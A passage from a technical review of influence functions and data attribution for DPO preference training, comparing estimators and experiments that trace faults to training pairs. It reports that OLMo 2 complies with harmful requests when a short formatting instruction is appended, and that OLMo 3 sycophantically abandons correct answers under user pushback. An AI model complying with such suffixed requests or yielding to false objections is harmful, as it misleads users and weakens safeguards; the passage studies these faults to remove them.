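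TRAK, from Park and colleagues, starts from a different place. It picks a model output that makes the problem look like logistic regression, linearises that output in the parameters, and uses the known leave-one-out formula for logistic regression on randomly projected gradients. For ordinary classifiers, the output is the log-odds of the correct class. In DPO the "correct class" is the recorded label, whose probability is $\sigma(m)$, so the log-odds are

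$$\log\frac{\sigma(m)}{1-\sigma(m)} = \log\frac{\sigma(m)}{\sigma(-m)} = \log e^{m} = m.$$

The reward margin is already the output that TRAK needs. Linearising it around the trained parameters gives $m_i(\theta) \approx m_i(\hat\theta) + J_i^\top(\theta-\hat\theta)$, and the loss $-\log\sigma(m_i)$ becomes a logistic regression with features $J_i$ and a fixed offset. Let $\psi_i = PJ_i$ be the features after projection by a random matrix $P$. The predicted change in a query pair's margin when pair $i$ is absent is

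$$-\sigma(-m_i)\;\psi_q^\top\Big(\sum_j \sigma(m_j)\sigma(-m_j)\,\psi_j\psi_j^\top\Big)^{-1}\psi_i.$$

Apart from the projection, this is the Gauss–Newton score. TRAK also averages over several trained models, which would require several DPO runs. This is practical for small adapters but less so for a full model. Zhang, Moya, Xiao and their co-authors all use other estimators for DPO, and it is unclear whether anyone has published a DPO version of TRAK.

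In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compare these kinds of methods on GPT-2 small, trained to predict the next token on about 233,000 text sequences. LoGRA, like TRAK, projects gradients and then inverts a curvature matrix, but it projects the two sides of each layer separately. LoRIF compresses the projected gradients further, so it can use more dimensions. The quality column gives the rank correlation between summed scores and the outputs of models retrained on subsets of the data.

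| Method | Rank correlation | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected dot product | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |

Leaving out the curvature ruins the scores in this setting. The result may not carry over to a short DPO run, but it is a reason to distrust the dot product as a default. The storage figures matter only to an analyst who expects many queries. EK-FAC stores no training gradients and recomputes them for each batch of queries, whereas LoGRA and LoRIF store them once. An analyst explaining a single behaviour can compute $v$, take its product with each pair's gradient, and then discard the gradient.

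Software built for next-token loss needs one change to process preference pairs. The projection methods that Li and colleagues describe build their curvature matrix from the loss gradients, which for DPO gives the empirical Fisher matrix. Multiplying each gradient by $e^{m/2}$ before adding it to the matrix gives the Gauss–Newton matrix instead. The gradients in the final product are not rescaled.

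### Checking the scores

The relative residual, $\|(G+\alpha I)v - \nabla f\|/\|\nabla f\|$, shows whether the solver worked. Moya and colleagues require it to be below $10^{-4}$ for their language models and at most $10^{-10}$ for a smaller network. For the language models, they store $D$ in bfloat16 but solve the small system in 64 bits. They note that a small residual confirms only that $v$ solves the sampled and damped system. The sample can still be useless, or $\alpha$ badly chosen, even when the residual is tiny.

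Recomputing the scores with different values of the damping $\alpha$ shows how much the ranking depends on it, and this takes little extra compute once one has the eigenvectors of $DD^\top$. Suppose pair A has an alignment of 10 along a direction with curvature 1, and pair B has an alignment of 1 along a direction with curvature 0.01. With $\alpha = 0.05$, their scores are proportional to 9.5 and 16.7, so B ranks higher. With $\alpha = 1$, they are proportional to 5.0 and 0.99, so A ranks higher. If the top of a real list changes this much between plausible values of $\alpha$, the ranking reflects the damping more than the data. Drawing a different 1,000 pairs for $D$ is an equally simple way to test how much the ranking depends on the sample.

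Agreement across checkpoints is harder to interpret because scores should change as margins grow, so one should compare the alignments $v^\top J_i$ before multiplying by the sigmoid weights. An alignment that changes sign between neighbouring checkpoints is poor evidence about the pair. Averaging hides sign changes, since scores of 5 and −5 have the same mean as two zeros, so the separate values are worth keeping.

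Summing the removal scores over the whole dataset is a check on convergence. At a minimum of the unpenalised loss, the training gradients sum to zero, so the scores must too, regardless of which matrix is used to approximate $H$. In the example with a hundred annotators, the scores sum to 1 for the votes for B and −1 for the votes for A. If the total for a DPO dataset is a large fraction of the sum of absolute values, training stopped while the measurement was still changing, and the scores do not estimate the effect of retraining to a minimum.

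Sign and bookkeeping errors need separate tests. With any positive definite curvature matrix, the predicted change in a pair's own margin when that pair is removed must be negative, so a single positive value indicates a bug. Sorting the pairs by completion length alone is another useful check. If this reproduces most of the top of the influence ranking, gradient norms are driving the ranking.

A more direct test is to take one small training step on the highest-ranked pairs and check whether the measurement moves as predicted, and whether it moves more than it does after a step on random pairs. Li and colleagues use a similar test, the tail-patch score, on models too large to retrain repeatedly. The one-step test can reveal a wrong gradient within minutes, but a ranking that passes may still fail to predict the effect of retraining from the start without those pairs.

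## Whether the scores predict the result of retraining

The direct way to test an influence score is to change a single example, retrain the model and compare the result with the prediction. Zhang and colleagues call this infeasible for a whole preference dataset. Most experiments on preference data instead change many examples at once and check whether the resulting model is better, rather than whether the prediction was accurate.

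| Experiment | Model | What changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moya and colleagues, single ties | Log-linear, 20 parameters | One tie added | Actual against predicted effect |
| Moya and colleagues, tie selection | Llama-3.2-1B | 100 to 2,000 ties added | Accuracy and reliance on irrelevant features |
| Zhang and colleagues, three-way split | Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-0.6B | Further training on a third of the pairs | Loss and margin on test pairs |
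| *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* | Reward model built on Llama-3.2-1B | Up to 30% of examples removed | Accuracy on test pairs |

Of these experiments, only the log-linear one checks predictions one example at a time. The three on language models have no leave-one-out check.

### Adding one tie to a log-linear model

If the two responses in a tie differ only in irrelevant features, training on the tie should make the model rely less on those features. Moya and colleagues measure this reliance by $E$, the average square of the part of the reward margin that comes from irrelevant features. Putting the gradient of a tie, $\frac12\tanh(m/2)J$, into the influence formula gives the predicted fall in $E$ from adding one tie to $N$ ordinary comparisons:

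$$A = \frac{1}{2N}\tanh\Big(\frac{m}{2}\Big)\,\nabla E^\top H^{-1}J.$$

At a margin of zero, $A$ is zero whatever the direction of $J$.

For the test, Moya and colleagues simulated five datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. Every response had ten relevant and ten irrelevant features. The simulated annotators sometimes chose the worse response, so the comparisons conflicted and the loss could have a minimum. For each dataset, the researchers built 500 ties, added each one separately with the weight of a single comparison, and re-optimised the model each time.

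The predictions had a relative error of 4.2%. This figure compares the overall size of the errors with the overall size of the effects, so the relative error for a tie with a tiny effect can be much larger. The predictions had the right sign for 99.8% of the 2,500 ties, which leaves about five with the wrong sign. The formula predicted that those ties would lower $E$, but they did not.

Moya and colleagues also tested their prediction for the average influence of ties with the same margin. Under their Gaussian model, this average is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, which is 0.12 at a margin of 0.5 and 3.9 at a margin of 4. They sorted the ties into ten groups by absolute margin, and the predicted average fell within the 95% confidence interval for every group.

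The formula therefore works well when its assumptions hold, but a model with 20 parameters and 1,000 comparisons is an easy case. The average leverage is only 2%, so the other comparisons strongly constrain almost every direction in parameter space. The LoRA adapters in the same paper have far more parameters than comparisons, so many comparisons may have leverage close to 1, which makes a local estimate much less reliable. Moya and colleagues say they test the quantitative predictions only where the theory's conditions hold.

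### Choosing ties for a language model

For Llama-3.2-1B they asked a different question: which ties should one add if there is room for only a few? They compared three ways of choosing from a pool of 2,000:

- The margin rule takes the ties with the largest absolute margins.
- The influence rule takes those with the largest predicted fall in the squared margin, using a damped Gauss–Newton matrix.
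- Uniform choice takes ties at random.

For each selection they trained a new adapter on the 5,000 original comparisons plus the chosen ties.

In the hotel task, irrelevant fields such as lobby size usually track a hotel's quality in the training data. In the emoji task, the safe answer usually contains more blue diamonds than the unsafe one. The main test reverses these correlations. With 500 ties, the margin rule reached 92.1% accuracy on hotels, compared with 74.6% for uniform choice and 30.5% with no ties. On emojis it reached 68.4%, compared with 59.3% for uniform choice. The influence rule also beat uniform choice on both tasks at every budget below the full pool. It performed about as well as the margin rule on hotels but worse on emojis.

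A model could do well on the reversed test by learning the opposite bias, such as a preference for small lobbies. Moya and colleagues therefore added a neutral test, in which the irrelevant features carry no information about quality. The table gives the results with 500 ties, averaged over three seeds.

| Rule | Hotels, neutral accuracy | Hotels, squared margin | Emojis, neutral accuracy | Emojis, squared margin |
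|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 73.4% | 27.38 | 71.1% | 20.69 |
| Uniform choice | 85.7% | 5.12 | 77.5% | 5.15 |
| Margin rule | 92.9% | 1.38 | 81.3% | 2.05 |
| Influence rule | 93.1% | 1.25 | 79.5% | 3.36 |

Selection clearly helps, but these results are weak evidence about whether the influence scores are accurate. The margin rule does not use the alignment, $\nabla E^\top H^{-1}J$, yet it does about as well on hotels and better on emojis, so all of the gain could come from the margin. The emoji ties all differ in the same single attribute, so their true alignments may be similar. In that case, an imperfect estimate of alignment mostly adds noise.

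Moya and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B with a single seed. With 500 ties on the reversed hotel test, the influence rule scored 66.2%, the margin rule 62.6% and uniform choice 27.2%. On emojis the margin rule again scored higher, with 71.1% against 68.4% for the influence rule. The influence rule's small lead on hotels is not reliable, because the margin rule's score fell from 55.7% with 300 ties to 46.0% with 400.

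These runs also show why the effect of a single example is hard to measure on a language model. Every rule selects the same data when it selects all 2,000 ties, yet accuracy on hotels still differed by up to 0.9 percentage points between training runs. Adding the whole pool raised accuracy by about 69 points, or 0.035 points per tie on average. The largest difference between runs was about 26 times that average. A leave-one-out test would need many repeated runs, or a measurement that varies much less between them.

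The result of retraining also depends on where retraining starts. Moya and colleagues both trained new models and continued training the model that had produced the scores. In the log-linear model, the two procedures gave the same accuracy to within $10^{-8}$ percentage points. In a small neural network with an L2 penalty, they differed by less than half a percentage point on the reversed test.

The gap between continued and new training was far larger for Llama on the reversed hotel test. With 100 ties chosen by the margin rule, continued training reached 67.3% and new training 55.9%. With all 2,000 ties, new training reached 95.3% and continued training 80.2%. Part of this gap arises because the continued model had already trained on the original comparisons. Even so, a score that depends only on the checkpoint gives one prediction for a tie, which cannot be right for both procedures if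 they respond differently.

### Why the middle of the ranking trained best

Zhang and colleagues scored ordinary preference pairs by gradient dot product with a validation set. After each of five epochs of DPO on 5,000 pairs, they split the pairs into thirds by score and continued training from that checkpoint on each third separately. They tracked the results on 300 test pairs.

Training on the lowest third raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero. The highest third lowered the loss only at first, while the middle third lowered it steadily. The pattern held for both models. When Zhang and colleagues used overlapping sets of 60% instead of thirds, the lowest and highest sets still did harm. They therefore propose the *truncated influence function*, which keeps a pair only if its score lies between a lower and an upper threshold.

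Their explanation is that annotators disagree, so the validation gradient is an imperfect guide and extreme scores are unreliable. But noise alone can't explain the result. If true scores and noise are normally distributed and the noise is equally large for every pair, a higher observed score still means a higher expected true score. For example, when half the variance is noise, a pair that scores 2 above average has an expected true score 1 above average. The top third should then be worse than its scores suggest, but still better than the middle third.

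The length of training is a more likely cause. The score is a slope at one checkpoint, so it predicts the effect of a small step. On that reading, the top third behaved as predicted, because its loss did fall at first. The score does not predict the effect of the hundredth step in the same direction, after many margins have grown large. The middle third also has an advantage that the score does not measure. Zhang and colleagues point out that well-learned pairs have small sigmoid weights, so their scores are near zero and they fall in the middle third. The model and the annotator agree on most of these pairs, and further training on them probably does little damage.

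The experiment therefore tests how useful a set of pairs is for further training, which can differ greatly from the influence of one pair. Suppose ten nearly identical pairs teach a model to refuse a dangerous request. Each has a small leave-one-out effect, because the other nine remain when it is removed, but removing all ten could produce a much worse model. Conversely, a pair may have a large effect on the validation loss when it is one of 5,000, yet contribute to overfitting when the model trains only on pairs like it.

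### Why a larger margin can go with a larger score

In Zhang and colleagues' data, pairs with larger margins tended to have larger influence scores, with a correlation of 0.67 on Llama-3.2-1B early in training. This seems odd because the sigmoid weight shrinks as the margin grows.

The correlation is with the signed score, though, and the weight affects only its size. The following derivation shows how alignment can make margin and score rise together. Let $u$ be the direction that lowers the validation loss fastest. Training and validation pairs come from the same dataset, so a short training run moves the parameters roughly along $u$, by $cu$ for some positive $c$. If margins are linear in the parameters and start at zero, then

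$$m \approx c\,J^\top u, \qquad \text{score} \propto \sigma(-m)\,J^\top u \approx \frac{1}{c}\,m\,\sigma(-m).$$

If a pair agrees with the rest of the data, its margin is positive even when the model isn't trained on that pair, and its score is positive for the same reason. Both are negative if the pair disagrees.

| Reward margin $m$ | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m\,\sigma(-m)$ | −1.76 | −0.73 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

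The curve rises until the margin reaches about 1.28, then falls towards zero. Margin and score therefore rise together while most margins are below that point. Their correlation should weaken once many margins exceed it, because the weight then shrinks proportionally faster than the margin grows. Memorisation weakens the correlation further, because a flexible model can give a pair a large margin that is unrelated to the validation pairs.

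Consistent with this account, the correlation on Llama-3.2-1B had fallen to 0.06 by the fifth epoch. The margin is therefore a usable substitute for influence only early in training. Even then, it predicts the sign of the influence better than its size, because the largest absolute scores belong to pairs that the model badly misranks.

### Substitutes that need only forward passes

Zhang and colleagues wanted a substitute because their gradient scores took almost 10 hours to compute. Besides the margin, they use a loss difference. They train a second copy of the model on the validation pairs and record how much this lowers the loss on each training pair:

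$$\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_{\text{val}}) \approx \eta\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta)^\top\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta).$$

The approximation holds if the second copy is one small gradient step of size $\eta$ from the first, and the right-hand side is then proportional to the dot-product score. In practice, the second copy trains for a whole stage, so the approximation is less accurate. On Qwen3-0.6B, the loss difference correlated with the score at 0.77, and this correlation declined more slowly than the margin's as training continued.

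The combined rule keeps a pair only if both its loss difference and its margin are in the middle of their ranges. Computing both quantities for the same 5,000 pairs took about 5 minutes, which is 120 times faster. The 5 minutes include the forward passes but not training the second copy.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the overlap between the pairs selected by the combined rule and those selected by the truncated influence function. On Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap was 0.77 after one epoch and 0.67 after five. Random selection would give an expected overlap equal to the share of the data in the larger of the two sets. If that share was 64%, as in the main experiments, an overlap of 0.67 is barely better than chance.

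For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into 48,908 training pairs and 12,227 validation pairs. The table shows how often a judge model preferred Llama-3.1-8B's answers after DPO to its answers before DPO, on UltraFeedback test prompts.

| Training pairs | Share of training set | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 77.6% |
| Random selection | 64% | 74.8% |
| Selection by an external reward model | 64% | 82.7% |
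| Middle margins only | 80% | 76.9% |
| Middle loss differences only | 80% | 82.4% |
| Combined rule | 64% | 84.0% |
| Pairs that the combined rule drops | 36% | 64.3% |

The combined rule did best, raising this model's average win rate over four benchmarks from 77.8% to 86.6%. This is a gain of 8.8 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 11.42%. Its overall figure of 13.58%, across models and training methods, is also relative. For Qwen3-8B, the paper reports an average gain of 15.14%, but the win rates in its table imply about 11.2%.

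The rule does find pairs that are bad for this model to train on, since having less data does not fully explain the poor result for the dropped pairs. The validation set is a representative sample with about 5,000 fewer pairs than the dropped set, yet training on it alone gave a win rate of 72.8%.

It is less clear that the rule succeeds because it approximates influence. Selecting by margin alone did slightly worse than using all the data. Selecting with an external reward model, which uses no information about the model being trained, came within 1.3 points of the combined rule. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the validation labels, the combined rule still reached 79.0%, even though this removed most of the information about which direction is good. Some of the gain probably comes from removing unusual pairs of any kind.

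One downstream experiment tests the gradient score itself. Zhang and colleagues computed the score in full for Pythia-410M, a much smaller model, and trained on the pairs that the truncated influence function selected. The win rate on UltraFeedback prompts was 85.4%, compared with 75.3% for training on all the data and 86.1% for the combined rule. This supports truncation as a way of selecting data, but again doesn't test the predicted effect of any one pair.

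### Filtering pairs during training

One can also drop pairs during training, which avoids relying on scores from a final checkpoint. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a filter for reinforcement learning and DPO, Dynamic Trajectory Valuation. Before each update, it takes the dot product of each example's gradient with the mini-batch's average gradient and removes examples with a negative result. In DPO, each example is a preference pair.

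The filter needs no validation set, because it assumes that most pairs in a mini-batch move the model in a useful direction. Jia and colleagues report that it improves performance and makes training more stable for DPO and two reinforcement-learning methods. The reported gains are evidence that the filter is useful, but each score applies to a single update, so it does not estimate how the finished model would differ without the pair.

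Each pair's own gradient is part of the average, which gives every pair some protection against removal. Substituting the DPO gradient into the score for pair $j$ in a mini-batch of $b$ pairs shows how much:

$$\frac{\sigma(-m_j)}{b}\Big[\sigma(-m_j)\,\|J_j\|^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\sigma(-m_i)\,J_i^\top J_j\Big].$$

The first term in the bracket is never negative, and it is largest for pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Jia and colleagues therefore offer a variant, DTV-Loo (for "leave-one-out"), that leaves the pair being scored out of the average and requires no retraining. They find that it does better in most settings.

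For DPO, leaving the pair out may not be enough. Suppose a mini-batch has seven correctly labelled pairs and one mislabelled pair, all eight margin gradients have length 1, and the mislabelled pair's gradient points exactly opposite to the other seven. At the start of training every weight is ½, so the seven correctly labelled pairs determine the direction of the weighted sum, and either filter removes the mislabelled pair.

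Later, the seven may have margins of 3 and the mislabelled pair a margin of −2. The seven then have a combined weight of 0.33, while the mislabelled pair has a weight of 0.88. The average gradient now points towards the wrong label, so the original filter keeps the mislabelled pair and removes the seven correct ones. DTV-Loo removes all eight. This case is extreme, but it shows that when margins differ, a minority of the pairs can contribute most of the gradient.

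The majority of comparisons can also be wrong. In the hotel task, most comparisons reward irrelevant fields, so a filter based on agreement could discard the comparisons that provide evidence against this shortcut.

### Pruning the data of a reward model

*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* comes closest to the leave-one-out definition among the language-model experiments here, because it removes examples and retrains from the original checkpoint. However, it trains a reward model rather than using DPO. The data are about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, without the source texts. The paper uses curvature to estimate each training pair's effect on 100 validation pairs, and compares this method with a plain dot product of gradients and with random removal.

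Removing the 10% of examples ranked most harmful by influence score raised test accuracy by 1.5% over training on all the data, the largest gain at any level of pruning. According to the paper, this gain is not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a gain of this size could easily be due to chance. Removing the examples ranked most harmful by dot product worked about as well as removing examples at random.

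Removing the most *helpful* examples had much larger effects. Removing the top 30% by dot product reduced accuracy to 50%, the level expected from guessing, while removing the top 30% by influence score reduced it only to about 56%. The dot product, though simpler, was thus better at finding the examples the reward model depended on. In contrast, Li and colleagues found that, for next-token training, leaving out curvature made the scores nearly useless.

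The paper's own rankings do not fit its suggested explanation. It suggests that helpful examples lie in flat regions of the loss, where the inverse Hessian is close to the identity and both scores work well, while harmful ones lie where the loss is steep. If so, the two scores should agree on which examples are most helpful, but their agreement on these was close to chance. They agreed strongly on the most harmful examples, which also makes it hard to see why only one of them should be good at finding those.

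Errors in the influence scores are another possible explanation. The paper solves for the inverse with the conjugate gradient method, which assumes that the curvature matrix stays fixed, but it estimates the curvature from a new sample of 20 examples at every iteration. The dot product may therefore have done better on helpful examples because the inverse was computed inaccurately, rather than because curvature is irrelevant to them.

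## Tracing an unwanted behaviour to preference pairs

A developer who finds a specific fault in a DPO model wants to know which preference pairs caused it. Xiao and Aranguri investigated this for OLMo 2 7B by ranking its 378,341 DPO pairs in several ways, removing or relabelling thousands of pairs at the top of each ranking, and retraining from the checkpoint before DPO. Their experiment therefore tests scores on large groups of pairs, whereas an influence score predicts the effect of a single pair.

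### A fault that appeared during DPO

After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complies with some harmful requests if they end with a harmless formatting instruction. It always refuses to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but when the request ends with "(no more than 50 words)", it complies in 95% of samples. The model before DPO refuses both versions. The effect is much weaker for most prompts. On 120 such prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, the DPO model gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter version did so 25% of the time.

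The behaviour probably comes from how the preference data were built. OLMo's developers had a pool of 20 language models answer the prompts and GPT-4o grade the answers. The highest-graded answer became the chosen completion, and a random other answer became the rejected one. If GPT-4o graded a harmful answer above a refusal, training on the resulting pair taught the model to comply. The pair with a mocking poem as the chosen completion and a refusal as the rejected one is an example.

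To represent the behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful requests with another language model. They sampled answers from the model before and after DPO, with and without a formatting instruction. They kept the 150 requests that drew harmful answers only from the DPO model and only with the instruction. Each request gave one query pair, whose harmless answer came from the model before DPO. The 120 test prompts come from a different source, so a ranking can't do well just by matching their wording.

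### Three ways to rank the pairs

The gradient-based ranking uses LESS, adapted to DPO as described earlier, to compare each training pair's gradient with those of the query pairs.

The activation probe needs no gradients. It uses the model before DPO and averages the layer-20 activations, the internal vectors computed for each token, over a completion. The probe vector is the harmful answer's average minus the harmless answer's, averaged over the 150 query pairs. Each training pair gets a difference vector in the same way, its chosen completion's average minus its rejected completion's, and the pair's score is the cosine similarity between that vector and the probe vector. When Xiao and Aranguri added twice the probe vector to layer 20 of the model before DPO, harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% on prompts with a formatting instruction but hardly changed on prompts without one. The vector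 therefore represents this behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

The probe score is related to influence but doesn't estimate it. If the model were log-linear, with the average activations as its features $\phi$, a pair's margin gradient would be $\beta(\phi_w - \phi_l)$, which is $\beta$ times its activation difference. The probe score would then be the cosine similarity between the training pair's margin gradient and the queries' average margin gradient. It would still leave out the curvature and the sigmoid weight.

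For the third ranking, GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 100, and a pair's score is the chosen completion's rating minus the rejected completion's rating. This ranking does not use the trained model or the query pairs.

### What removing and switching pairs did

The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after retraining. "Switch" means exchanging the chosen and rejected labels.

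| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Activation probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs reduced the harmful rate by 63%, the best result from removal. At 3,000 pairs, less than 1% of the data, the probe was the weakest of the three methods, while the judge's ranking reduced the rate by 54%. Removing more pairs from the judge's list did not reduce the rate further.

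Small differences in the table are unreliable. Xiao and Aranguri computed their confidence intervals by resampling test prompts, so the intervals do not account for variation between training runs. Removing random pairs should have little effect, yet the rates after random removal range from 6.67% to 8.18%. The 0.75-point gap between the probe and the judge at 30,000 could therefore be due to chance.

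Switching the labels of the probe's top 30,000 pairs reduced the harmful rate by 78%, but switching those of 30,000 random pairs still reduced it by 35%. Random switching adds label noise to about 8% of the data. By the earlier formula for random noise, this keeps margins near 2.45 unless the model memorises individual labels. Part of the 78% reduction may therefore come from weaker preference training overall.

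The damage to other capabilities supports this explanation. Switching the probe's 30,000 pairs lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 72.5% to 68.2%, and switching random pairs lowered it to 68.5%. The refusal rate on XSTest, a set of safe requests that sound unsafe, rose from 6.8% to 11.2% with the probe's pairs and to 10.8% with random ones, so the ranking made little difference on either test. Removing the probe's 30,000 pairs instead of switching them left GSM8K accuracy at 72.9% and raised the XSTest refusal rate only to 9.2%.

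The first-order formula gives flipping a pair's label a larger effect than removing the pair, at every margin. If the pairs all push the model the same way, flipping their labels should therefore do more than removing them, but with 3,000 pairs it did less under all three rankings. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that training needs a minimum number of correct labels to overcome the noise, but they didn't test this. Their explanation also doesn't account for why removal, which adds no correct labels, worked better.

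They also tried removing all answers from suspect source models. For each ranking, they found the four models whose chosen answers appeared most disproportionately among the top 3,000 pairs, then dropped every pair containing an answer from any of them. A variant of the probe, which scores a pair by its closest match among the 150 query vectors, led to the lowest rate in the paper, 1.17%. But the four models it identified wrote the chosen answers in 92,622 pairs, almost a quarter of the dataset. They ran no control that removed four other models, so the size of the cut may explain some of the reduction.

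### The price of each ranking

Ranking the whole dataset with the probe took 12 H100-hours, or about \$30. LESS took 128 H100-hours, or \$320, and the judge cost \$500 in API fees. Xiao and Aranguri say the tenfold saving applies once the probe exists.

Building the probe took far more work than using it. The search for query pairs drew 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests, with and without an instruction, from two models. GPT-5-mini rated all of these answers, about 3.2 million in total. The judge method cost \$500 for about 757,000 ratings, so at the same price the search would cost about \$2,100. LESS also uses these query pairs, while the judge method doesn't need any. A developer who already has examples of the fault could avoid most of this expense.

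### Why the gradient ranking did worse at 30,000

LESS did better than the probe when removing 3,000 pairs and about equally well at 12,000. At 30,000, the harmful rate with LESS rose to 5.78%. Xiao and Aranguri suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for examples unlike the queries, while activations capture similarity of meaning and stay reliable further down the list.

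If the extra 18,000 pairs in the LESS list were irrelevant, removing them should have left the rate near 3.1%, but it rose. Many of them may have taught the model to refuse, although switching their labels should then have raised the rate too, and it stayed at about 2.5% between 12,000 and 30,000 switches. An unlucky training run could also explain part of the rise. Removing only those 18,000 pairs, with several random seeds, would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

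The LESS scores are also a rough substitute for influence on OLMo 2, since they come from a separate adapter and ignore curvature. Their failure at 30,000 is evidence against this ranking but not against a damped Gauss–Newton score, which the experiment did not include.

### When removing 60,000 pairs changes little

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same kind of probe failed on another behaviour, OLMo 3 7B's tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects. The test used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, followed by challenges such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 7B changed its answer in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% after.

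The preference data has no obvious source for the model's tendency to give in to false objections. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs contain a multi-turn conversation, and a search found 11 in which the user makes a factual correction. None of those 11 rewards giving in to a false objection. When a language model rated how far each completion endorsed the user's view, chosen and rejected completions scored almost the same.

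Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs with a probe and removed up to 60,000 of them, or 23% of the data, without effectively reducing the behaviour. They conclude that a large part of the dataset causes it, with each pair contributing a little. In half of the pairs, the chosen answer comes from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer comes from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gives in to objections about 22 times as often. DPO could learn this difference in style from ordinary answers that never show it directly.

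Several of their experiments fit this account:

- Across 15 pairings of teacher models, the log-ratio of the two teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.
- Reversing every label in the Qwen half of the data changed the trained model's rate from 35% to 0.6%. The reversed model was also worse in general, with its accuracy on the full question set down from 57.7% to 39.3%.
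- Training on 75,000 random pairs from this half was enough to reach about the same rate as the original DPO model.

The random-subset result is weaker evidence for a spread-out cause than it looks, because if 1% of the pairs caused the whole effect, a random sample of 75,000 would still contain about 750 of them, which might be enough. The stronger evidence is that no method has found a special subset. A second method, logit-linear selection, scores a pair by how much a system prompt to "yield to social pressure" raises the chosen answer's likelihood relative to the rejected one's. With OLMo's own training settings, training on the top 25,000 pairs made the model no more compliant than training on 25,000 random ones.

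Neither search used gradient influence, so a small influential subset could still exist. The probe may also have been weaker than the original, because Blank and colleagues took activations for the two answers from different checkpoints, before and after DPO. Xiao and Aranguri had tried this version in their own setting, where it raised harmful answers to only 19%, compared with 29% for the version they adopted.

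### Why the scores of similar pairs don't add up

Near-identical pairs can each have a small effect but a large combined effect. When a developer removes some of them, the margins of the rest fall. This raises their sigmoid weights, so each remaining pair contributes a larger gradient in the same direction.

In the following numerical example, ten identical pairs share one margin $\theta$, and a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$ pulls it towards 0. With $\lambda = 0.158$, the sum of the ten losses and the penalty is lowest at $\theta = 3$. The measurement is $\theta$ itself.

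| Pairs removed | Margin after retraining | Sigmoid weight of each remaining pair | Sum of influence scores | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 0.051 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 2.47 | 0.078 | −0.39 | −0.53 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 0.210 | −0.70 | −1.67 |
| 10 | 0 | none remain | −0.78 | −3.00 |

Removing half of the pairs lowers the margin by only 18%, and a single remaining pair preserves 44% of it. Yet the group's full effect is almost four times the sum of the scores. The inverse Hessian accounts for the other pairs' rising weights only to first order. It also includes compensation from all ten pairs, even those that the developer has removed.

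The sycophancy data show a similar pattern. When Blank and colleagues cut a random sample of the Qwen pairs from 100,000 to 50,000, the increase in sycophancy over the model before DPO shrank by only 28%, though the smaller sample also meant fewer training steps. A filter that finds the right kind of pair but removes only half of them may therefore have little effect. Moya and colleagues added ties one at a time, so their small prediction error doesn't show how accurate their predictions would be for large groups of pairs.

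### A second-order correction

The earlier correction for squared margins is one case of a general formula in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. For a group $S$, with $u_S = H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell_i$ and $H_f$ for the second-derivative matrix of the measurement, the predicted effect of removal is

$$\frac1N\nabla f^\top u_S + \frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_f\,u_S.$$

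The second term, which is the correction, is a sum over all combinations of two examples in the group. For DPO with linear margins, substituting the loss gradients gives the contribution of pairs $a$ and $b$ as

$$\frac{1}{2N^2}\,\sigma(-m_a)\,\sigma(-m_b)\;J_a^\top H^{-1}H_fH^{-1}J_b.$$

The formula still uses the first-order parameter shift $u_S$, so it does not model the rising weights of the remaining pairs. In the example with ten identical pairs, the measurement is the margin, so $H_f$ is zero and the prediction stays at −0.78. If the measurement is instead the DPO loss on a held-out pair with the same margin, removing all ten pairs raises that loss by 0.645. The sum of the scores predicts an increase of 0.037, and the corrected score predicts 0.051.

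Basu, You and Feizi (2020) proposed expanding the parameter shift to second order, which includes some of the change in weights. In the same example, this gives a change in margin of −1.15, still far from −3. The paper on interaction-aware influence argues that this expansion is unstable for non-convex models. Adding it to the paper's own score either changed the results little or made them much worse.

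The paper's experiments tested the correction on classification and regression losses, with models from logistic regression to a small image network. The groups consisted of similar examples, which are hard cases for additive scores. The correction improved the rank correlation with retraining in all six settings, by up to 0.67.

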